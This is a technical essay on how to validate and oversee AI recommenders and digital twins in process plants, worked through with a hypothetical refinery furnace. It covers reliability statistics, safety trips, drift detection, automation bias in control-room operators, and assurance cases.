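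The unbroken 35-day run is good evidence that the controller could run the column safely under the conditions of those weeks. It is much weaker evidence of a saving, because it included no days under the old method for comparison. Even if the 35 days were split between the two methods, the trial would be too short to measure a small saving on the invented furnace. With 17 pairs of days and a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would extend about 1.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily miss a saving of 1%.

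The field test that followed at the same plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, lasted almost a year and covered a much wider range of weather. Yokogawa reported that the controller used 40% less steam than conventional manual control. The figure is again the developer's own, but ordinary daily variation would not easily explain a reduction that large. A change in the feed or the product could still account for part of it, so plant operators should ask how Yokogawa chose the periods it compared.

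### Claims for digital twins

In a December 2023 briefing, the National Academies committee agreed with specialists that publicity around digital twins "currently outweighs the evidence base of success". It wanted researchers to separate what twins have achieved from what people hope they will achieve. One reason for the gap is that in many studies the twin never influences equipment. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated feedback from the model to the physical system.

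*Digital twin integration in metalworking* (Villegas-Ch and Gutierrez, 2025) credits a digital twin with 30% less material waste, a 40% lower rejection rate for milled parts, and a return on investment of 233% over five years. These figures come from what the paper calls a longitudinal evaluation, which follows the same factory over time. Such an evaluation can show that performance improved, but not that the twin caused the improvement unless it also rules out other changes, such as new cutting tools, simpler parts or better-trained machinists.

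The study's detailed validation case doesn't show whether following a twin's advice leads to fewer rejected milled parts. It concerns a tank that mixes chemicals for surface treatment, which the researchers chose because it had good instruments. Their rule for full deployment tests the twin's predictions, since it depends on the share of test cases in which the simulation stays within a set tolerance.

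A buyer also needs to know how many parts a percentage reduction is based on. If a factory rejected 20 of 200 parts before the change and 12 of 200 afterwards, its rejection rate would have fallen by 40%, but chance could easily explain the difference. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the factory had rejected 200 of 2,000 parts before and 120 of 2,000 afterwards. For the five-year return, the buyer should know how many of the five years the factory measured and how many it forecast.

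Milling is well suited to a better trial, because a factory makes many batches and one batch usually has little effect on the next. The factory could pair similar batches and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair follows the twin's advice. An inspector who doesn't know which batches followed the advice would then count the rejected parts.

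## What operating history can prove, and when it expires

A trial can measure an average saving within months, but it will probably miss a dangerous mistake that the software makes once in ten years. Suppliers therefore like to cite long periods of trouble-free operation. Such a record is good evidence that failures are fairly rare, but much weaker evidence that they are as rare as a dangerous process requires. A change to the plant or the software can also make the record irrelevant.

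### Three divided by the hours

Suppose the furnace recommender makes dangerous proposals at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it makes none in T hours is

P = e^(−λT)

For a 95% upper limit, engineers find the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. If e^(−λT) = 0.05, then λT = ln 20, or about 3, so

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/T

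A year (8,760 hours) without failure gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about one failure every four months. A system that failed at that rate would still have a 5% chance of getting through a year without failing. Yokogawa's controller ran a distillation column for 35 days. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the limit would be one failure every 12 days.

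Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about 342 years. 342 furnaces could supply this evidence in one year, but only if they all ran the same software under similar conditions and every plant reported its failures. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the rate to 4.7/T, where T is the total operating hours, and the time required to 541 years.

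Operating hours are the wrong unit for rare situations. If a furnace has had only two cold starts, a year of steady running is almost no evidence about the next one. After n independent starts without failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per start is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 78% after two starts, and it takes 59 starts without failure to bring it down to 5%.

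The record must also include failures. If a tube overheats between two thermocouples, the log may show no fault. A dangerous proposal that an operator rejected also counts as a software failure, even though the furnace came to no harm. A log that omits such cases measures the combined performance of the software and the operators, so the plant can't use it to justify closing the loop.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it gave a false alarm or missed a hazard. They found that these records can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data conservatively.

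### Two papers from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait an average of over a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

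Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to avoid the wait. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

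The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, at least two of three versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. So a plant that checks its recommender against a second twin can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, since both may be wrong about the same weak burner.

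Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure. For this observer,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean year, the chance of another is 50%, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. It would take a billion clean hours to give a 50% chance of a billion more.

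They also explain why repairs bring less and less improvement. Frequent faults appear early, and programmers remove them first. In one command and control system, total testing grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

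Operating history is still useful, because both arguments concern targets far stricter than many recommenders need. If a plant can accept one dangerous proposal in 10,000 hours, 3.4 years of operation without one is enough evidence, provided the failure rate is constant and failures are independent.

### What earlier evidence can add

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers use what they know about a system before it starts running, without assuming more than they know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a starting confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value, ε. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim being assessed.

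To claim a rate below p after T clean hours, the worst case puts θ at ε and the remaining belief just above p. This gives

confidence = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. Starting with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers reduces this to 69 million, while starting with only 10% confidence raises it to 476 million. The formula gives the following times for the furnace recommender.

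| Starting confidence that the rate is 100 times lower than the claim | To claim 10⁻⁴ per hour | To claim 10⁻⁶ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Classical calculation, no starting belief | 3.4 years | 342 years |
| 90% | 0.9 years | 86 years |
| 10% | 5.9 years | 593 years |

Strong earlier evidence makes the moderate claim much easier to support, but the strict claim still cannot be supported. Someone who starts with 95% confidence needs no operating history, but then the difficulty is justifying that starting figure.

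A supplier's track record rarely justifies strong starting confidence in a new system. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successful projects out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n+1)/(n+2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its system had the required failure rate, and for a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour nobody could have established that for even one of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong starting confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That argument applies only to the safety system, so it can't justify confidence in a learned recommender.

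The method also still assumes a constant failure rate and independence, but on a furnace the danger increases as coke builds up. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. They also stress that the method is conservative only for the claim being assessed. The belief that gives the worst case for an upper limit on the failure rate may not give the worst case for the chance of a year without failures, so assessors have to redo the calculation for each claim.

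### Leaving safety to something else

A plant can avoid most of this burden by designing the process so that a bad recommendation alone can't cause an accident. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower failure rate have to add separate safety mechanisms.

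On the furnace, that mechanism is the fuel trip, an independent protection layer with its own temperature sensor, logic and valve. Its faults stay hidden until somebody tests the trip or needs it. If the trip develops a fault once in 50 years and technicians test it once a year, a fault lasts six months on average before a test reveals it, so the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.08%.

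Suppose the recommender has run for a year without a dangerous proposal, so the upper limit on its rate of dangerous proposals is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. With the monthly tests, the limit on dangerous proposals that also get past the trip is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This can support a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would take more than three centuries of operation to support from the recommender's history alone. With yearly tests, the limit is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too high for that target.

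Multiplying the rate of dangerous proposals by the trip's probability of failure works only if the recommender and the trip fail independently. If 5% of dangerous proposals come from a thermocouple that reads low, and the trip uses the same thermocouple, the trip will miss at least that 5% no matter how often technicians test its valve.

IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries, limits how much engineers may rely on an ordinary control system for safety. Unless the system was built to the standard, they may not assume that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of 10, or that it causes dangerous situations less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). A fuel limit programmed into the furnace's ordinary controller is useful, but it can't replace the trip.

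IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, allows engineers to accept a component as "proven in use". They must document its history in a specific configuration and show that the earlier conditions were close enough to the new ones and that dangerous design faults are sufficiently improbable. A recommender that retrains every week has no fixed configuration, so it can hardly qualify this way. The history must also be long enough to support the required failure rate. For a function that works continuously, the lowest safety level requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which takes 34 failure-free years to show by the 3/T rule. The next level takes 342 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

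ISO/IEC's newer technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A furnace recommender with a separate trip belongs to the second group, which is the easiest to defend because the safety case doesn't depend on the AI. Nemko, a certification company, notes that the report contains no mandatory requirements. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow. ISO/IEC still listed part 3 of the series as a committee draft when the comment period on that part closed on 11 April 2026.

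### Damage below the trip point

A trip acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, so it does not prevent damage that builds up below that limit. Suppose the furnace's trip acts at 680 °C, and its tubes last 100,000 hours at 650 °C but lose half of their remaining life for every additional 12 °C. If the twin reads 12 °C too low, the recommender could run the metal at 662 °C while predicting 650 °C. The tubes would then last less than six years instead of more than eleven, without the trip ever acting.

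A recommender can also do damage without raising any temperature. If it postpones a tube inspection by a year, the delay produces no reading that could trigger a trip. A fuel setting that spoils the product or makes coke form faster may stay well inside every safety limit.

Accidents also become more likely when a trip is needed more often. If a trip fails on 1% of demands and the furnace needs it once in ten years, an accident will occur about once in 1,000 years. If an optimiser pushes the furnace so close to the limit that the trip has to act once a year, an accident will occur about once in 100 years. Each unplanned shutdown requires a restart, which has its own dangers.

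The plant therefore needs slower safeguards alongside the trip. Its engineers can add up the tube life used at each temperature, limit the hours above 640 °C, measure the tubes at every cleaning, and keep inspection dates that the recommender can't move. They should also count trip demands and treat an increase as a warning.

### Finding drift with a running sum

A record that once justified the recommender loses value as the furnace changes. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, point out that physical systems, unlike software, keep changing after installation through wear, maintenance and user error. They propose running the usual validation comparisons continuously during operation, and demonstrate this on a gantry crane of the kind used in ports. The continual checking that the National Academies call for must also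 track changes in the model, the data and the decision.

A simple alarm on large errors is slow to find a small, lasting shift. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small errors until they become convincing. Suppose the furnace twin's errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation σ of 5.5 °C. Let e be the measured peak minus the predicted one, so that dangerous underestimates count as positive. After each reading, the software calculates

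S(new) = max(0, S(old) + e − 2.75)

It subtracts an allowance of 0.5σ (2.75 °C) so that ordinary scatter doesn't accumulate, and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5σ (27.5 °C). Here are nine readings after a fault made the twin underestimate the temperature by about one σ.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e (°C) | 4 | 9 | −1 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
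| Sum S (°C) | 1.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 8 | 16.25 | 16.5 | 21.75 | 24 | 31.25 |

No single error exceeds the plant's limit of 12 °C, but the sum raises an alarm at the ninth reading. The shift matters because about 12% of predictions now underestimate the peak by more than 12 °C, up from about 1.5%.

The next table compares the test with a simple alarm for any single underestimate above 3σ, or 16.5 °C. It gives the average number of readings before each one triggers, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

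| Lasting shift | Cumulative sum | Single error above 3σ |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | About 940 | About 740 |
| 0.5σ | 38 | 161 |
| 1σ | 10 | 44 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |

With one infrared measurement a day, the cumulative sum detects a one-σ shift in about ten days and gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A second sum, with the sign of the errors reversed, can detect overestimates.

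These figures don't hold for minute-by-minute data. If a disturbance changes the error and holds it at the new value for two hours, an ordinary error of 5.5 °C adds 2.75 °C to the sum every minute, and the sum reaches the threshold after ten minutes. Over the full two hours, any error above about 3 °C is enough to trigger an alarm. That happens in 29% of disturbances, so the plant would get three or four false alarms a day, and the operators would soon ignore them.

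Engineers can space readings further apart than the disturbances last, though ten readings at four-hour intervals take 40 hours. They can also predict each error from the previous one and test only the part the prediction doesn't explain, or choose the threshold by running the test on old data from healthy periods.

Continuous checking has limits that a better statistical test can't remove. Mertens and Denil note that a system in normal operation produces data only for the conditions it runs in, and that engineers can't repeat an experiment at will. A furnace that stays at 95 t/h all summer provides no new evidence about how it behaves at 110 t/h.

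When a twin updates its coke estimate, the adjustment can also mask drift in the test, so engineers should run the test on the thermocouple they left out of the updates and monitor the coke estimate too.

An alarm doesn't identify its cause, so a technician should check the thermocouple against the infrared camera and inspect the burners before anyone retunes the model. Meanwhile, the recommender should stop making proposals that depend on the doubtful prediction.

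### What to test again after a change

The dates of some changes are known, so the plant can act on them without waiting for an alarm. The table below gives a reasonable minimum for the hypothetical furnace and isn't taken from a standard.

| Change | What is now in doubt | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new type of oil | Heat uptake, speed of coking, domain of validation | Comparison with measurements and interval coverage on the new oil, while running silently |
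| A replaced thermocouple | Signal range, position, offset | Signal check through to the screen, comparison with the infrared camera, and a trip test if the trip uses it |
| A cleaning or burner repair | Tuned constants | Reset of the coke estimate, then daily comparisons until the errors are stable |
| A retrained model | All earlier results for the model | Withheld data, response to fuel changes, intervals, domain checks, replay of past incidents, silent running |
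| A supplier's software update | Possibly everything, including units and connections | Acceptance tests, replay beside the old version, and all the retraining tests if the model has changed |
| A new goal or limit for the optimiser | Accuracy at the settings it will now choose | Replay to find those settings, then small live steps |

The tests needed after a change depend on what the change could have affected. A new thermocouple doesn't alter the code, so engineers don't need to verify the code again. Suppliers of cloud software sometimes change a model without telling their customers, so the contract should require notice and let the plant keep the old version.

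Some old operating history may still count after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

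Zhao and colleagues made a similar calculation for a new version of a car whose predecessor had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the original claim. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, because doubt about the change outweighs most of the old record. Replaying past incidents on a furnace model from before and after retraining is one way to support the belief that the new version is no worse.

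If engineers can't support that belief, the count of clean hours restarts at zero. If the supplier changes the recommender every month, no version collects more than about 730 hours, which supports an upper limit of one dangerous failure every ten days. The plant can instead hold ordinary updates and install them together once or twice a year, after running the new version silently beside the old one. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the plant needs a shorter set of tests for them and should return the system to advisory mode until the remaining tests are complete.

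## Whether operators catch wrong recommendations

Returning a recommender to advisory mode protects the plant only if operators reject its wrong recommendations. If it makes 50 wrong recommendations and operators accept 80% of them, 40 wrong actions still reach the plant. Operators would have to reject 45 of the 50 to reduce wrong actions by a factor of 10.

### Two rates

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) summarises Lee and See's 2004 theory of trust in automation, which treats trust as the belief that a technology will help a person reach their goals in uncertain, complex situations. People who trust a system more than its abilities justify rely on it where it fails (misuse). People who trust it too little reject help they could have used (disuse).

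To measure whether operators rely on recommendations appropriately, a plant needs both the share of correct recommendations they accept and the share of wrong ones they reject. One rate is not enough, because an operator who rejects every recommendation catches every wrong one. Suppose the operators in the example also accept 96% of the correct recommendations.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
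| 950 correct recommendations | 912 | 38 |
| 50 wrong recommendations | 40 | 10 |

The operators make the right choice in 922 cases, but they would have been right in 950 if they had accepted every proposal. Their check may still be worth having, because accepting a bad proposal costs more than rejecting a good one. In the silent-running example, a good proposal saves €2,000 and a bad one loses €50,000. At those figures, the 10 bad proposals the operators stopped would have cost €500,000, while the 38 good ones they turned down would have saved €76,000. A plant that looks only at the share of right choices would miss this difference and conclude that its operators do more harm than good.

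### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, such as adding fuel because the recommender proposes it, even though another screen shows that the tubes are too hot. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as overlooking a failed burner because the recommender gave no warning. Complacency is closely related and means checking the automation too rarely.

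In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias affects experts, beginners and teams, and they found that training or instructions can't prevent it. A plant therefore can't assume that adding a second operator, or reminding operators to check every proposal, will solve the problem.

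A more accurate recommender gives operators less practice at catching its mistakes. If it makes one proposal an hour and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one appears about every six weeks. With five crews sharing the shifts, each crew sees one roughly every seven months. The plant is still much better off than it would be with 50 wrong proposals in 1,000, but most of that improvement comes from the software, and operator approval may add very little.

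Operators also lose practice at the task. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe how long periods of monitoring leave operators out of the loop until the automation fails and they suddenly have to take over. Someone who hasn't chosen a fuel setpoint for a year has little to compare a recommended one with. Even a careful check achieves little if it relies on the same thermocouples as the twin.

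Operators are less likely to catch a wrong recommendation when they are under time pressure or handling alarms, because they have less attention left for checking. An operator with two minutes to respond and forty active alarms may have no realistic alternative to accepting the recommendation.

### Students in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues tested support for control-room operators in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff, and their average age was 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23. The first group had unprioritised alarms and procedures on paper. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that identified the fault, warned of its consequences and proposed a short list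 of steps.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), the AI's probabilistic model of the process compares possible actions and recommends a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h. A learned controller then suggests an exact value, such as 5.6 m³/h, which the system uses only if it lies within that range.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, a methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed, and in the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a temperature controller failed and set off a flood of alarms, while the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating. The table compares participants who had the AI with those who had only the on-screen procedures. The times, from Mietkiewicz and colleagues, run from the start of the fault until the participant switched the relevant control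 to manual. The error results come from the 2025 paper, which apparently describes the same experiment, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence.

| Fault | Reaction time without AI | Reaction time with AI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s | No significant difference |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | No significant difference |
| Temperature control, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s (not significant) | No significant difference |

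The AI made people much faster in the two simpler scenarios. The experiment didn't detect a reduction in errors, but it could have missed one because the analysis included only 21 people from each of these two groups. It had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 50% to 10%, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30%.

During the alarm flood, the AI did not clearly improve speed or reduce errors. Amazu and colleagues' comparison of the first two groups suggests that prioritizing the alarms did reduce errors there. This result is tentative because they made 31 comparisons between those groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, a refinery might do well to prioritize its alarms before buying a recommender.

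Mietkiewicz and colleagues say in their abstract that the AI can reduce cognitive workload, but the overall workload score didn't differ significantly between participants with and without it. Participants with the AI did report less frustration. But they scored lower when observers questioned them about the situation during the scenarios, which the researchers attribute to possible over-reliance. A questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference.

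The lower scores may have another cause. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers asked the AI group partly different questions, such as what the AI's suggestion was about. They also asked that group's first question as early as the second minute, whereas many other participants heard theirs around the sixth. Because the two groups didn't take quite the same test, it is reasonable to suspect a loss of awareness, but the effect isn't established.

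These scenarios contained equipment faults, and the AI's advice was meant to be the right response, so the experiment shows how useful good advice can be. It can't show how often people would have rejected bad advice, which is the larger gap for a plant that relies on human approval.

In the 2024 observations, many participants preferred the written procedures to the AI, and some turned to it only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. This is worrying because people then rely on the advice most when they have the least time to check it. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedures together, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Dropping the AI in such cases might protect a plant from a wrong recommendation that contradicts its procedures, but here it made people discard help that was probably sound.

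### A specialist and students in other control rooms

Wenskovitch and colleagues tested an early prototype of ACAT, a recommender for power grid operators, in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US. ACAT uses a neural network to propose what operators should do when the loss of one line or transformer could overload others or disturb the voltage. The only participant, a specialist in this kind of analysis, worked through seven scenarios with and without the tool over three partial days.

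He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, one of which he solved from memory. The overall effect on time wasn't statistically significant. In the hardest scenario he took about a third longer with the tool, partly because ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation.

ACAT also recommended cutting off customers' electricity too often, which operators treat as a last resort. The specialist rightly rejected that advice and resolved every scenario without cutting anyone off, and his expertise clearly helped. But such a proposal is easy to question, whereas a furnace operator can't tell from a proposal to add 5% fuel whether the tubes will reach 635 °C or 655 °C.

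He also distrusted advice that may have been useful. In five scenarios, he rated his trust in ACAT between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. Yet in two of those five, he resolved the problem with less disruptive changes to the grid when he had the tool, though practice may explain the difference in one of them because he had already seen the scenario without it. In four other scenarios, his changes were more disruptive with the tool than on his first attempt without it. In one of these four, the difference was large enough to come mainly from a different choice of solution.

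Experts can also make a good plan worse when they carry it out. In one scenario with ACAT available, the specialist found a complete solution on a trial copy of the grid. On the console that represented the live grid, he then left out a step because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough, and some equipment stayed outside its limits. A test of human approval should therefore record both whether operators accept a proposal and what they do after accepting it.

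Mietkiewicz and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of support systems based on fixed rules for nuclear power. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) asked graduate students to act as operators and identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With the system, the students took less time, made fewer errors and had a lower mental workload. Kang and Lee (2022) reported faster responses and less workload in simulated emergencies. Neither study measured how well people understood the situation.

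The evidence from students mostly concerns how fast they work when the advice is helpful, and the evidence from a professional comes from one person using a prototype. Students may miss faults that an experienced operator would recognise at once. But experienced operators may have learned over several years of good recommendations that the system is usually right, and an hour of training cannot reproduce that experience. The student results could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about real crews.

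### Explanations, displayed uncertainty and judging first

A NASA presentation argues that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. It proposes transparency, because operators who can see what the system is doing should understand the situation better. The control-room experiments above give this plausible idea little support. The formaldehyde system showed participants the fault and its consequences, but they didn't score higher on awareness. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that greater transparency alone may not build trust, since the specialist's main complaints included the quality of the advice.

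More trust is not necessarily better, because operators may also accept more wrong recommendations. For example, an explanation might raise acceptance of correct recommendations from 90% to 98% and acceptance of wrong ones from 60% to 80%. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, operators would make the right choice 941 times instead of 875. A supplier could truthfully advertise better decisions, even though the number of wrong actions reaching the plant would rise from 30 to 40.

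An explanation probably helps an operator catch a mistake only if it includes something the operator can check. Suppose a digital twin predicts the wrong peak temperature because it doesn't account for a weak burner. The explanation "The coke is 2 mm thick, so the peak will be 635 °C" would still sound convincing. Adding "This prediction assumes that all burners give full heat" would give the operator a reason to check the flames through an inspection port.

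Displayed uncertainty has a similar weakness. Suppose the software marks 100 of the 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Operators examine the marked recommendations closely and reject 90% of the wrong ones, but they check the rest less carefully and reject only 5% of the wrong ones. They catch 28 of the 50, compared with 10 before. If the software estimates its uncertainty poorly and marks only 5 of the wrong ones, the same behaviour catches about 7. Operators then catch fewer wrong recommendations than they did without the display, because the absence of a warning reassures them.

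A third idea is to ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the recommendation. Amazu and colleagues (2024) advise plants not to show the AI's suggestions immediately and to encourage operators to rely on their own expertise first. They based this advice on what they observed and didn't test it. The idea is sensible because an operator who has already written down "no more than 2% extra fuel" will notice a proposal of 5%. It also keeps manual skills in use. However, operators may stick with a poor first answer, and the extra step could use up most of the time the AI saves.

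Operators of a furnace that takes 20 minutes to settle usually have time to record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, but operators in a grid emergency may not. The manual in the ACAT experiment required them to correct the most serious voltage problems within 15 minutes. The plant could ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of ordinary proposals and on all proposals near a limit. The recorded answers would show how often the advice turned a right decision into a wrong one.

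None of these experiments compared how often operators rejected wrong advice with and without an explanation, an uncertainty display or a first judgement. Before counting any of the three as a safeguard, a plant should measure how it affects the plant's own operators.

### A test with known wrong recommendations

Engineers can test directly whether operators catch wrong recommendations by inserting some in a simulator and counting how many the operators catch. They start with a list of ways the advice could go wrong. For the furnace, a thermocouple might read 20 °C low, so that a proposal with a predicted peak of 635 °C would take the metal to 655 °C. The recommender might use hour-old data. It might also give no advice while a burner fails, which tests whether operators notice a problem without a prompt.

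For each case, the engineers note what an attentive operator could have seen in the real control room, such as a conflicting reading from the infrared camera. If 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations leave no visible sign, even perfect operators would miss those 20, and the plant needs another safeguard against them.

The wrong recommendations have to be rare enough that operators don't expect them. With one recommendation every ten minutes, two four-hour sessions contain 48, so at a 5% error rate two or three would be wrong. The first wrong one is the most informative, because operators who have caught one will be on their guard. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compared wrong advice with missing advice at the first failure after a series of correct results.

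The participants should be the plant's own operators, from every shift, with their usual displays, phone calls and alarms. They can know that the simulator sometimes gives bad advice, as long as they don't know when. Some sessions should include an alarm flood or a short deadline. The engineers should also run the same cases without the recommender, to find out whether operators make the same mistakes unaided.

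An operator catches a wrong recommendation by rejecting or correcting it before the action could do harm. If an operator approves the fuel increase and reverses it five minutes later, the engineers record a late catch and calculate whether the tubes would have overheated before the reversal. They also count rejections of good advice. The control system's logs can supply much of this data, including how long each approval took and which displays the operator opened first. Amazu and colleagues found that some such records help predict whether an operator will resolve an alarm, so the plant could also monitor these records between tests.

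The number of operators limits what the test can prove. Suppose 20 people each see one wrong recommendation and 16 catch it. The measured rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. At the lower end, 44% of wrong recommendations would reach the plant. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90%, and so reduce wrong actions by a factor of 10, the plant would need 29 operators to each catch one wrong recommendation, with no misses. Few furnaces have that many operators, and giving the same people more cases only partly solves the problem, because they will be looking for the next mistake.

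## Making the case and granting permission

The refinery now has many results for its furnace recommender. The twin's intervals have passed their coverage test, the software blocks unfamiliar conditions, and 16 of 20 operators caught a planted mistake. The manager cannot decide from any one result whether the recommender may start proposing fuel changes to the night shift. Somebody has to combine the results and write down the reasoning so that others can check it for mistakes.

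Engineers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the safety cases of the 1970s, which had to explain how a system's design, checks and tests together made it safe.

### A short case for the furnace

The refinery's claim might be that following the recommendations keeps the peak tube-metal temperature at or below 650 °C in at least 98% of operating hours. The conditions are a feed rate of 80 to 110 t/h, an oil included in the tests, all burners working, at most one fuel change an hour, and an operator who approves each change. The claim expires at the next cleaning. The plant can accept exceeding the limit in 2% of hours because this damage is slow. An hour at 662 °C uses as much tube life as two hours at 650 °C, so if 2% of the hours were that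 hot, the tubes would age about 2% faster. The fuel trip protects against much higher temperatures.

The argument uses the plant's existing margins. If the predicted peak is at most 635 °C, the prediction is at most 12 °C too low and the overshoot is at most 3 °C, then the actual peak is at most 650 °C. The claim therefore depends on four smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Criterion set before the tests | Doubt that would defeat it |
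|---|---|---|
| The twin underestimates the peak by more than 12 °C in at most 1% of hours | No such error in 299 daily infrared measurements, at least 59 of them with over 3 mm of coke | Technicians skipped the difficult days |
| The furnace overshoots by more than 3 °C after at most 1% of fuel changes | No such overshoot in 299 past changes | The hottest spot overshoots more than the thermocouples do |
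| The software gives no advice outside its domain | It blocks all 50 test cases | A burner weakens and no sensor shows it |
| The operator sees the proposal the twin calculated from current data | No altered or outdated proposal in the site acceptance test or 90 days of silent running | The supplier has updated the software since |

If none of 299 independent cases fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%. The two 1% allowances add up to the 2% in the main claim.

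Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of an argument to be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The furnace argument fails this test. Suppose the feed rate drops ten minutes after the operator approves more fuel. All four smaller claims could be true and the tubes could still overheat, because less oil is carrying the heat away. The engineers would probably have missed this gap in a looser argument. To close it, they need a fifth claim, that the ordinary controls reduce the fuel when the feed falls, and evidence for that claim.

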